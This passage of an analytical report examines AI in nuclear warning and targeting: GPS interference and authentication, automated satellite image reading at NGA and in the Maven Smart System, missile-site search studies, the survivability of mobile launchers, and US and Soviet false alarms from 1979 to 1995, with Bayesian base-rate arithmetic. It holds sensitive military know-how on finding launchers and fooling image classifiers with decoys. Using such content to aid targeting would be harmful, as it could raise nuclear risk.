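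How much accuracy the warning chain needs depends on the task. A warhead travels about seven kilometres a second, so a radar clock that is wrong by a thousandth of a second misplaces it by about seven metres, which hardly matters for warning. An error of a full second misplaces it by about seven kilometres, and fusion software might then match the radar's report to the wrong object or create a second track for a missile that doesn't exist. Because many sensors take their time from the same satellites, one fault could cause errors in several sensors at once.

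Errors in a radar's own position carry over to the missiles it tracks, so if a ship's navigation system places it a kilometre too far east, the ship reports every missile a kilometre too far east. The large fixed warning radars are less exposed because engineers have surveyed their sites, whereas warships and transportable radars have to find their position again after every move. Some interceptors also use GPS. The U.S. Navy's SM-3 combines it with inertial sensors on the way to the target and then homes in by infrared, so jamming would matter most before infrared homing begins. Drones that depend on satellite navigation for the whole flight are more vulnerable, which explains much of the interest in using cameras to navigate.

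GPS satellites also carry the main American sensors for detecting nuclear explosions. The sensors look for the X-rays and radio pulse from an explosion, and for the double flash of light it produces in the atmosphere. To locate an explosion, the system uses the navigation equations in reverse. Four or more satellites time the arrival of one flash to find where and when the explosion happened, much as a receiver on the ground times signals from four satellites to find its own position. A timing error of a microsecond corresponds to 300 metres of distance.

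These sensors help with detection, warning and attack characterisation, which Hays lists as the first of the five functions that the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review assigns to NC3. They matter most to a president who waits for proof before retaliating, but their readings can be wrong. In September 1979 an American Vela satellite, from an earlier generation of detectors, recorded a double flash over the southern oceans, and experts still disagree about whether it was a nuclear test. A learned classifier might help separate nuclear explosions from lightning and sensor faults, but nobody has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1980, so it would have almost no modern examples to learn from.

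Damage to GPS satellites would blind their detonation sensors, but jamming on the ground doesn't, because the sensors don't use the navigation signal that the jammer drowns out. An attack on the satellites meant only to throw off conventional bombs could therefore also make it harder for the United States to confirm a nuclear explosion. Hays notes that China is deploying weapons that threaten the satellites NC3 depends on.

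### Safeguards that need no training data

Several protections against interference work without machine learning, and their limits are easier to state than those of machine learning. One is authentication, which Galileo has offered to all users since July 2025. The satellite adds a short code, computed with a secret key, to its navigation message and publishes the key a little later. The receiver then uses the key to recompute the code and checks that the two match. Anyone can forge a valid code once the key is public, so the receiver must already know the approximate time to check that the code arrived before then.

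Authentication shows that the message is genuine, but doesn't guarantee that the signal came straight from the satellite. Someone could record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it, and the delay would make the receiver miscalculate its distance from the satellite. Military GPS signals offer stronger protection because the ranging code is secret, so an outsider can't generate it in advance. Neither method stops jamming, so engineers also use antennas with several elements to reduce reception from the jammer's direction. Soner and colleagues designed their classifier to run on such a unit.

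Comparing the satellite position with other instruments' readings catches many remaining faults. If the position jumps five kilometres in a second while the inertial system has measured 250 metres of travel, the receiver should reject the jump, and this check does not require machine learning. Airliners can also navigate by ground transmitters, and Latvia's authorities say that flights remain safe for this reason. Learned detectors are most useful alongside these measures, for example by warning of weak jamming early or choosing the right filter. Unlike the mathematics of an authentication code, which is the same on every receiver, their error rates may change with a new antenna or jammer.

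### Could interference look like the start of an attack?

An attacker might well jam satellite navigation before a strike, so warning officers have reason to treat a sudden loss of GPS as a possible sign of one. The sign is weaker where interference is common. If attackers would jam before 90% of attacks, and jamming occurs on 1% of ordinary days in a region, then jamming there multiplies the odds of an attack by 90. If it occurs on 60% of ordinary days, as it might near a war, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

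Growing interference has therefore made each incident weaker evidence of a coming attack, at least around the Baltic and the Middle East. Officers who are used to constant jamming may also ignore it when it does precede an attack. Software can err in both directions too. A threat-assessment program trained on data from 2021, when interference was rare, would overreact today, while one trained on recent data from the Baltic might dismiss real preparations for an attack as routine interference.

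Much jamming is also defensive. Armed forces use it to protect bases and cities from drones, so a rise in jamming may mean that a country fears an attack rather than plans one. A classifier might identify the type of signal, and satellites might find the transmitter. That would help to distinguish a lorry driver's illegal jammer from a military unit's, but it would not show why the operator switched it on. There is no publicly known case of a nuclear warning centre mistaking GPS interference for preparation for a nuclear attack, although such an incident would probably stay secret.

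The risk is greater if the interference reaches the warning system or the satellites. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning and attack-assessment systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider a nuclear response. A country that disabled GPS satellites to protect its troops from guided bombs might regard that as an ordinary act of war. But the same satellites carry sensors that detect nuclear detonations, so US officials could see their loss as an attempt to blind the country before a nuclear strike.

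## What does automated reading of reconnaissance images feed into?

How an officer interprets sudden jamming depends partly on what reconnaissance images have shown in the preceding days. Satellites take far more of these images than people can review. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that in 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, an American satellite imagery company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Software therefore processes the images first, and in some cases no person checks them afterwards.

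In the United States, much of this work falls to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which turns images and maps into intelligence. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the agency's mission was targeting, warning and safety of navigation. Most of the publicly available numbers on automated image reading concern targeting. The role of automated reading in warning is harder to trace, and its role in finding nuclear missiles is mostly a subject of debate.

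### From image to report

A camera sharp enough to show a vehicle covers only a narrow strip of ground, so planners have to choose where to point it. They often base that choice on a sensor with a wider view or an intercepted radio signal. Analysts can't open every image that arrives, so they have to choose which ones to look at. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, who manages NGA's operations, said in June 2026 that analysts first run computer vision, which helps show which images deserve attention, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*.

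The software then searches each image for objects. A vehicle or building in a sharp photograph, unlike a rocket in an infrared warning image, has an outline that a network can learn to recognise. One common method cuts the image into overlapping squares and scores each square for the presence of a target, such as a missile site. Because the squares overlap, a real site usually produces high scores in several neighbouring squares. The software discards the low-scoring squares, groups the remaining ones that lie close together and reports each group as one candidate.

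To find changes, the software lines up two images of the same place and computes the difference in brightness at each point x:

D(x) = |I₂(x) − I₁(x)|

A large difference between two images of the same site may mean that a vehicle has left, but it may also come from a longer shadow, fresh snow or a slight error in lining up the images. Learned models can reduce these false changes. When analysts already know the layout of a missile base, they are usually looking for changes such as an empty shelter.

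Next, the software ranks the candidate objects it has found. An analyst with time for 50 candidates never sees the 51st, so a poor ranking can hide an object that the detector found. The analyst confirms or rejects each candidate, works out what it means and adds the result to a shared map or a written report. People are still better at interpretation, and ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* notes that algorithms have a limited ability to interpret context.

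Baker said that NGA feeds analysts' findings back into its AI systems. This should make the models better at rejecting false candidates, but it helps less with missed objects, because analysts correct the detections that the software shows them. An object that the software missed becomes a training example only if somebody finds it by other means.

NGA also issues some products that no analyst has handled, which it labels "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), as Freedberg (2025) reported for Breaking Defense. Whitworth said that military commanders, the secretary of defense and the president need to know when no person has handled what they are looking at. In principle, an unchecked reading could therefore reach the president, who decides on nuclear retaliation. Readers can learn from the label that a machine generated the product, but not how often such products are wrong.

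The scale is large, though some of the figures are second-hand. In 2024 NGA said that it was automating its work for the Indo-Pacific region with the goal of "tracking every ship, every day". The agency tracked movements at 49,000 airfields, according to the Ukrainian site Hvylya's summary of a WIRED article by the journalist Katrina Manson. NGA also buys analysis from companies through programmes such as Luno, and 85% to 90% of the contracts awarded under Luno use some form of AI, according to Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*.

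Accuracy is less well documented. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that "there are some metrics" for the agency's models. In August 2024 he also announced a trial scheme to accredit image-reading models used across American geospatial intelligence, according to the *Whitworth transcript* (2024). He linked the scheme to positive identification, meaning certainty about what an object is, and said that the country or an alliance might have to apologise for mistakes. Accreditation could give commanders a reason to trust a model, but outsiders would need the test results to judge how much trust it deserves.

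### A search for missile sites

University research shows more clearly how well automated search works. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) searched about 90,000 square kilometres of southeastern China, an area roughly the size of Portugal, for air-defence bases. These sites are 200 to 250 metres across, and many have a recognisable pattern of launch pads.

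Three students who had experience with satellite images, but not with missile sites, first searched the area by eye. They took an average of 60 hours and found 12, 14 and 15 of the 16 sites. Two of the 16 were missing from the open-source list the researchers started with, and all three students found both.

The researchers then trained a network on 94 sites elsewhere in China. They mirrored, rotated and shifted each picture to turn those few examples into almost 900,000. The network and the grouping step narrowed the search as follows:

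| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Image squares scored | 19.7 million |
| Squares with a score of at least 99% | about 9,300 |
| Candidate sites after grouping | about 2,100 |
| Known sites | 16 |

Four novices reviewed the candidates in an average of 42 minutes, or little more than a second for each. Their accuracy matched the students', at about 90% on the F1 score, which penalises both missed sites and false alarms:

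F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of sites correctly found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed sites. Marcum and colleagues say the assisted search was 81 times faster, but this counts only the reviewers' time. The computers took about 13 hours to scan the images, after roughly a day of preparation and training. The saving in reviewers' time is still considerable, because computer time is much easier to add than trained analysts.

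More than 99% of the candidates were false, so the network would have been useless without the reviewers. A share this high is normal when the object is rare and the search area is large. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, calculate that a detector with 99% accuracy could make 88,000 errors in 10,000 square kilometres. They warn that analysts who review so many errors tire of them and come to distrust the software.

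That paper also improved on the 2017 search, which some of the same researchers had carried out. A newer network reduced the number of candidates to 354. Further networks then searched around each candidate for the parts of a site, namely launch pads, missiles, launch vehicles and groups of vehicles. A small program combined the results:

| Method | Sites found (of 16) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
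| 2017 network | 16 | about 2,060 |
| 2020 network | 16 | 338 |
| With parts, keeping every site | 16 | 39 |
| With parts, highest F1 score | 15 | 11 |

In the last two rows, removing another 28 false alarms also meant missing one real site, which is the usual trade-off. Missile sites are so rare and important that most users would probably accept the 28 false alarms to find one more.

These results probably overstate performance somewhat. Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations of methods on the same 16 sites, and the best of them will usually do better on those sites than in a new region. Even a method that finds all 16 might have a true detection rate of only about 80%. The 16 also include only sites that people knew about, so failing to find a well-hidden base that everyone else had missed would not count as an error.

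Computers can also search faster now. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes a system that searched 119,000 square kilometres in two hours and detected 3,200 fracking wells. Doubling the number of processors halves the search time. Its developers report that its models find over 90% of the objects being searched for, but this figure doesn't account for false alarms. Nobody was trying to hide the wells, so the search is better evidence of the system's speed than of its ability to find military targets.

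### Maven

The best-known military use of automated image reading is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to label objects in drone video. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS distinguishes the wider programme, which includes the image-reading models, from the Maven Smart System, the software platform where people use the models' output.

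The platform puts data from many sources on one map. In 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 sources, including satellite images, radar and drone video. The platform draws a yellow box around each possible target that a model detects. The user can then select the target, compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order an attack and watch its effects, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that people previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

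The platform saves a lot of labour. According to CSIS, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An exercise is easier than a war in some ways, but that is unlikely to explain a hundredfold reduction in staff.

Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the total at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). An account holder may rarely use the system, so the Marine Corps's monthly figure is more informative. Some 5,500 Marines used it in a single month last summer (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). An agreement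 of 1 October 2026 opened it to the whole Corps. NATO is introducing it too, and its command in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to start integrating it in the spring (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*).

Officials usually cite the number of targets as evidence of Maven's value. They credit it with helping American forces to strike more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, more than 2,000 in 96 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. The overall average was about 340 a day, about a third of the first day's rate. These totals don't measure how many targets the software found first, how many detections people rejected or how many strikes hit something other than the intended object. CSIS suggests that the platform can speed up decisions without loss of judgment or rigour, but the strike totals can't establish that.

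Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The Corps still gained from the software despite this lower accuracy, probably because it could help choose which of a million images a person should examine. The models have presumably improved since.

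Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The report also covers a March 2026 memorandum that gave the platform permanent status in the Pentagon's budget and ordered its oversight moved from NGA to the Pentagon's AI office. The move separates the platform from the agency that had begun to accredit image-reading models, so it is more important that NGA and the AI office apply the same tests.

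Maven now also uses a large language model, which can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. CSIS identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude. After a dispute over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon ordered suppliers to remove it from their defence products. Anthropic is contesting the order in court.

By the grades of evidence used for the warning chain, Maven is clearly fielded for conventional targeting, but its link to nuclear forces is less certain. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command uses it. That includes Strategic Command, which also has conventional and support tasks, so the report doesn't show that nuclear planners rely on Maven. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon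 to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

### Forecasting a launch

The same tools might show that a country is preparing to fire a missile. Reuters reported in 2018 that the Pentagon was funding secret research into using AI to anticipate launches of nuclear-capable missiles and to track mobile launchers, in North Korea and elsewhere. Officials and companies call the period before a launch "left of launch", because it lies to the left of the launch on a timeline.

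A forecasting program needs a record of normal activity at each base. It might use repeated images to count the vehicles at a garage, note whether shelter doors are open and check for fuel trucks or cleared roads. It then compares today's pattern with those that preceded earlier launches. *Countering missile threats 'left of launch'* (Werner, 2026) reports a discussion among American officials and company executives about combining visible, infrared and radar images for this purpose. One speaker, Dan Chang of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, distinguished foundational intelligence, gathered long beforehand, from the indications and warnings that appear as a launch approaches. He said the two must work together on a timeline that may be very short or last for days.

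Suppose a country tests missiles on ten days a year. The program raises an alert before nine of these tests, but also on 36 other days, when crews are training or moving equipment. It misses only one test, but four out of five of its alerts are false. With more images it might learn to tell drills from launch preparations, unless the crews make them look alike.

An infrared satellite detects a launch that has already happened, and a radar may be able to confirm it within minutes, but even a good forecast concerns a decision that the other country's leader may not have made yet. If no missile flies, the forecasting program may have been wrong, or the leader may have changed his mind, perhaps because he noticed the other side's response. As with launch detection, engineers can check the program against tests but not against real attacks.

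Preparations are also much easier to stage than a rocket plume. A government may send launchers out of their garages to signal resolve or to protect them from a feared strike. An image can show that the launchers have moved, but not why.

The main advantage of a forecast is that hours or days of notice let a government point more sensors at a base, alert its missile defences or telephone the other side. These steps do limited harm if the forecast is wrong. Destroying the missile on the ground would be an unprovoked attack if the forecast were wrong, so it calls for far stronger evidence. The United States has not publicly documented an operational forecasting system of this kind. Gurpartap Sandhoo, whose Space Force agency is building a constellation of missile-tracking satellites, said at the event Werner covered that its job "really starts at launch".

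### Can mobile missiles still hide?

Russia, China and North Korea carry some of their nuclear missiles on large vehicles that can launch them. An enemy can find the coordinates of a silo years in advance, but a mobile launcher in a forest may have moved since the last photograph. These countries can therefore expect some launchers to survive a first strike and be available for retaliation. The United States has no mobile land-based nuclear missiles and depends on submarines to be able to retaliate after a first strike, so better image reading threatens its forces less than its rivals'.

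Some analysts believe that such launchers are losing their protection. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making all kinds of nuclear forces easier to destroy. Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 specialists for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025) and concluded that new technology undermines the old assumption that nuclear forces are relatively safe from non-nuclear attack. They emphasise that software can search much more than images. A smartphone may exchange up to 200 data fields with a phone mast, and the daily habits of crews and suppliers could reveal where a unit is.

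Shaw and colleagues also cite the Ukrainian drone attack of June 2025 on five Russian air bases, which reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. It showed that non-nuclear weapons can strike part of a nuclear force, but bombers parked at known airfields are far easier to find than dispersed launchers. The interviews also record expert opinion rather than tests of tracking.

An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to find nearly every launcher. If it succeeds against each launcher with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finding all n is pⁿ. For a force of 100:

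| Success against each launcher | Chance of finding all 100 | Launchers missed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

With a 95% chance of finding each launcher, the attacker has only about a 0.6% chance of finding them all. For even odds of finding them all, the chance for each launcher would have to be about 99.3%. The weapon also has to work, and the launcher has to be in the same place when the weapon arrives. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher can move 20 kilometres during the half hour that an intercontinental missile takes, so the attacker would have to follow it continuously or strike from much closer.

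The 0.6% figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. An attacker might instead have a method, such as access to the force's communications, that works 90% of the time. When it works, the attacker finds each launcher with probability 99.9%, and when it fails, the attacker finds about half of them. The average is still 95% per launcher, but the chance of finding all 100 rises from 0.6% to about 81%. A force whose launchers share one detectable habit may therefore be much less safe than it would be if detections were independent. The attacker also takes a risk, because about 49 launchers survive if the method fails.

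An attacker might also accept a few surviving missiles if it expected its missile defence to shoot them down. At four shots per warhead, the United States would use 20 of its 44 interceptors against five missiles with one warhead each and no decoys. Most leaders would probably still find the risk intolerable, given the record of those interceptors and the damage that even one warhead could do to a city.

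Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND policy institute, disagrees. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), he argues that AI can help those who hide and deceive as well as those who search, and that it may make war more confusing rather than more transparent. The 1991 Gulf War provides some evidence for his view. Coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but investigators later could not confirm that the aircraft had destroyed any. Iraq used decoys and moved its launchers quickly. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but Iraq was also easier to search than Russia or China would be, because the coalition controlled its airspace.

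Decoys can protect launchers even when the attacker can see every object. Suppose 300 convincing dummies stand among 100 launchers. An attacker who can't tell them apart has to strike all 400, and if it has weapons for only 100, it will miss 75 real launchers on average. A good classifier would remove this advantage, so the value of decoys depends on how well software can tell them from real launchers.

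The closest published figures come from Cannaday and colleagues, whose program for recognising air-defence launch vehicles found 99.7% of them in test pictures. The rate fell to 97.5% when they added similar-looking objects to the program's examples of what to reject. If those rates applied to 100 mobile missiles, the chance of finding them all would fall from about 76% to 8%. These were also vehicles at known missile sites, in pictures that people had already selected. A launcher in a tunnel or under trees may not appear in any usable picture.

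Researchers have also known for more than a decade that tiny, calculated changes to an image, which a person wouldn't notice, can make a network misclassify it. A pattern placed outdoors to do this would have to work from several angles, in changing light and at the satellite's resolution, against a network whose details are secret. Nets, cloud cover and dummy vehicles are probably more dependable. As with warhead decoys, deception is harder when the searcher combines several kinds of sensor. But a country can also mislead a trained program by always deploying its launchers one way in peacetime and then another way in war, because the program will have learned only the peacetime habit.

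The searcher can check its software only against launchers it has found, and the hider can't run the enemy's classifier on pictures of its own camouflage. Geist's argument is most persuasive here, because an attacker that can't count the launchers it has missed has good reason to doubt a high success rate. The argument that launchers can be found is stronger for a small country such as North Korea, which has fewer launchers, less room to hide them and weak air defences.

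Deterrence may depend as much on what a government believes an adversary's software can do as on what it can actually do. A government that thinks its launchers have become visible may disperse them earlier in a crisis, let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital, or adopt launch on warning. Each step makes the force harder to disarm but raises the risk of a launch by mistake. Extra launchers, better decoys or submarines could be safer responses, but they take years to build. Because the adversary keeps its software's real error rate secret, the government may take the riskier steps in response to a capability that doesn't exist.

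## How often would a launch warning be false?

A government that adopts launch on warning depends entirely on the warning being right. The best public evidence of how often warnings are wrong comes from the United States in 1979 and 1980, when a run of false alarms led Congress to investigate. There is much less evidence on Soviet and Russian alarms, and most of it is second-hand.

### Counting the alarms

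Two U.S. senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe two levels of conference call below the missile attack conference, which brings in the president. In a missile display conference, duty officers at the command posts examine an unusual reading. If they suspect a threat, a threat assessment conference brings in senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and sets off the first steps to protect the forces. The senators' counts cover 18 months:

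| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The false-alarm rate therefore depends on which level counts as a warning. Officers examined a possible threat to North America about 98 times a year, but fewer than three alarms a year led to a threat assessment conference. The table also leaves out some errors. NORAD told the senators that its computers or communications equipment might send out false data two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of such cases before June 1980.

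Many warnings come from real rocket launches. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*, the American warning centre handled up to 600 launches a year under General John Piotrowski, a later NORAD commander. The satellites detected those launches correctly, but officers still had to establish that none was an attack.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast misidentified an old rocket body, about to fall out of orbit, as a missile from a submarine. William Odom, a White House military aide who was on the call, wrote in a memo that morning, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that the radar had indicated "with high confidence" a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. He found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left, according to *Colonel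 Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) by the National Security Archive, a private institute that publishes declassified documents.

In March 1980 Soviet forces fired missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of their training, and the first estimate of where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reports in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once officers had established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Union. The other two conferences began with faults in NORAD's own computers.

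### The test attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the usual story, that a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer, a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. The separation between testing and live operation had failed. NORAD had seen this danger and asked for a separate test computer, but did not get one for lack of funds. After the false alarm, the government paid $16 million for a test centre at another site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

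The screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter how officers recognized the warning as false, in a report that Odom (1979) forwarded within two weeks in *NORAD False Alarm*. The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly. Their officers found contradictions in less than a minute, because the infrared satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars showed no missiles either. Brown says that officers ruled out an attack in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

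Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off during the alarm, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on how the nuclear forces responded. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says that bomber crews went to their aircraft and missile crews went on higher alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had been ordered to raise their alert. Brown's account dates from much closer to the event, but he had reason to reassure the president.

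The most alarming story from these months comes from a later memoir by Robert Gates, a colleague of Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was one minute from telephoning Carter when he learned that a reported attack by 2,200 missiles was false. The National Security Archive dates the episode to November 1979. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) places it in June 1980 but gives the cause of the 1979 alarm. The episode may well have happened, but this confusion makes it poor evidence of how either alarm unfolded.

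### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in the equipment that composed them began to replace some of the zeros with twos at random. The sensors and the computers that analysed their data were working properly. NORAD's own screens received the data by another route, so they never showed the false numbers.

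The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to Carter, describes the first sign of the fault. On 28 May the screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and an alternate Pentagon command post briefly showed 9,000. Nobody took alert action. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles from submarines, and the count soon jumped to 200. Within two minutes the command had sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The numbers kept changing, and at one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

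Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different posts saw different figures. Even so, the alarm lasted 32 minutes. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD chronology, shows that the Pentagon called a missile display conference 14 minutes after the first false display. The Pentagon's duty officer later raised this to a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the threat assessment conference also set off a standard procedure to protect commanders, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

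NORAD then installed software to catch a repeat and ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error returned on 6 June and the new software failed to stop it. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their aircraft, and took 17 minutes to end the alert. GAO lists this as another threat assessment conference, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, says the incident stayed below that level. Afterwards, NORAD changed the message format and added a display of what it was sending to the other posts. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' before alerting the crews.

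The senators concluded that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be right, because starting bombers' engines by mistake is a premature reaction but still many steps from a nuclear attack. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, GAO's summary of its testimony, says that false events continued after the repairs.

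### The alarms of 1983 and 1995

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. According to *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), the system had mistaken unusual sunlight passing through clouds for rockets. It therefore failed at telling missiles from their background, the task engineers now want to give to learned models.

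The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. He knew that the system was new and relatively untested, and he later said that nobody starts a war "with only five missiles". He must have decided within minutes, since a real missile would have arrived in about half an hour. This account depends largely on what Petrov said years later, whereas the American alarms left minute-by-minute records.

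On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a real rocket that looked like the start of an American attack. It was a large research rocket that scientists had launched from the Norwegian coast. Kimball reports that President Boris Yeltsin said the launch had led him to activate his mobile nuclear command system. By most accounts, Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Within minutes, the rocket's path led away from Russia, which showed that it wasn't an attack. Yeltsin's statement is the main evidence that the alarm reached him, and it doesn't show whether his commanders thought an attack was likely.

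### What is a warning worth?

None of these alarms had an attack behind it, but that doesn't show how far an officer should believe the next one. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, does:

P(attack | warning) = P(warning | attack) × P(attack) / P(warning)

The left side is the probability of an attack once a warning has arrived. P(attack) is the base rate, the probability before the warning. Since false warnings usually come as a number per year, it is easier to compare the real and false warnings expected in a year:

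share of warnings that are real = d × a / (d × a + f)

Here d is the chance of detecting an attack, a is the yearly probability of one and f is the number of false warnings a year. The following example is purely illustrative. It uses a single system that detects 99% of attacks:

| Situation | Yearly probability of attack | False warnings a year | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
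| Ordinary year, original system | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Ordinary year, better system | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Crisis, original system | 1 in 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Crisis, better system | 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 50% |

In the first row, the system would produce an average of 0.00099 real warnings and one false warning a year. Only about one warning in a thousand would be real, even though the system detects 99% of attacks. Better detection would hardly change this. In the third row, reducing the detection rate from 99% to 90% would lower the share of warnings that are real only from 9% to about 8%.

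The crisis rows spread the chance of attack over a whole year, but most crises are shorter. If the same 1 in 10 chance fell within two weeks, the original system would produce an average of about 0.04 false warnings in that time, and 72% of warnings would be real. But the false-alarm rate might rise during a crisis. Hart and Goldwater report that moving or reconfiguring sensors led to routine conferences, and a government in a crisis may well do both.

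Wright credits low tension between the superpowers with making American officers sceptical in November 1979. Such scepticism is reasonable when the base rate of attack is low. By June 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, tension was much higher and the base rate had probably risen, but officers still rejected the false numbers. The sensors had detected no launches, which was strong evidence against an attack. The value of a second sensor depends on whether its errors are independent of the first's, which is harder to know when software merges their reports.

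The details of a warning, such as the number of missiles it shows, also affect how likely it is to be real. Suppose half of all false alarms would show as few as five missiles, but only one real attack in a hundred would begin that way. Seeing five missiles would then divide the odds of an attack by 50, so the probability that a warning was real would fall from 9% to about 0.2%. Petrov's reasoning was sound on assumptions like these, but it would have been wrong if the United States had planned to open a war with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders.

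### Which of these errors could machine learning prevent?

A learned model can correct only errors at its own step. Applied to the known incidents, this gives a mixed picture:

| Alarm | Source of the error | Would a better classifier have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Falling rocket body taken for a missile | Probably |
| November 1979 | Simulated attack on live screens | No |
| March 1980 | Real missiles, uncertain early track | Perhaps, with a faster estimate of the impact point |
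| June 1980 | Faulty chip after the analysis | No |
| September 1983 | Sunlight taken for launches | If it had learned from similar light |
| January 1995 | Real research rocket | If it had learned from similar rockets |

If a classifier had prevented both the October and March conferences, there would have been two threat assessment conferences over those 18 months instead of four. That would have been useful, but far short of the tenfold improvement in the worked example. Preventing the other two took separate test computers and a better message format. Another program might have ruled out 220 missiles landing without an explosion, but a short fixed rule could do the same.

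Machine learning is most promising for filtering out familiar false alarms, such as those from clouds and fires, because satellites provide plenty of examples of them but few or none of very unusual harmless events.

A simple classifier shows why unfamiliar events cause trouble. Suppose it uses one measurement, x, which is about 2 for glints and about 6 for missiles, and training has given it this rule for the probability of a missile:

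p = 1 / (1 + e^−(2x − 8))

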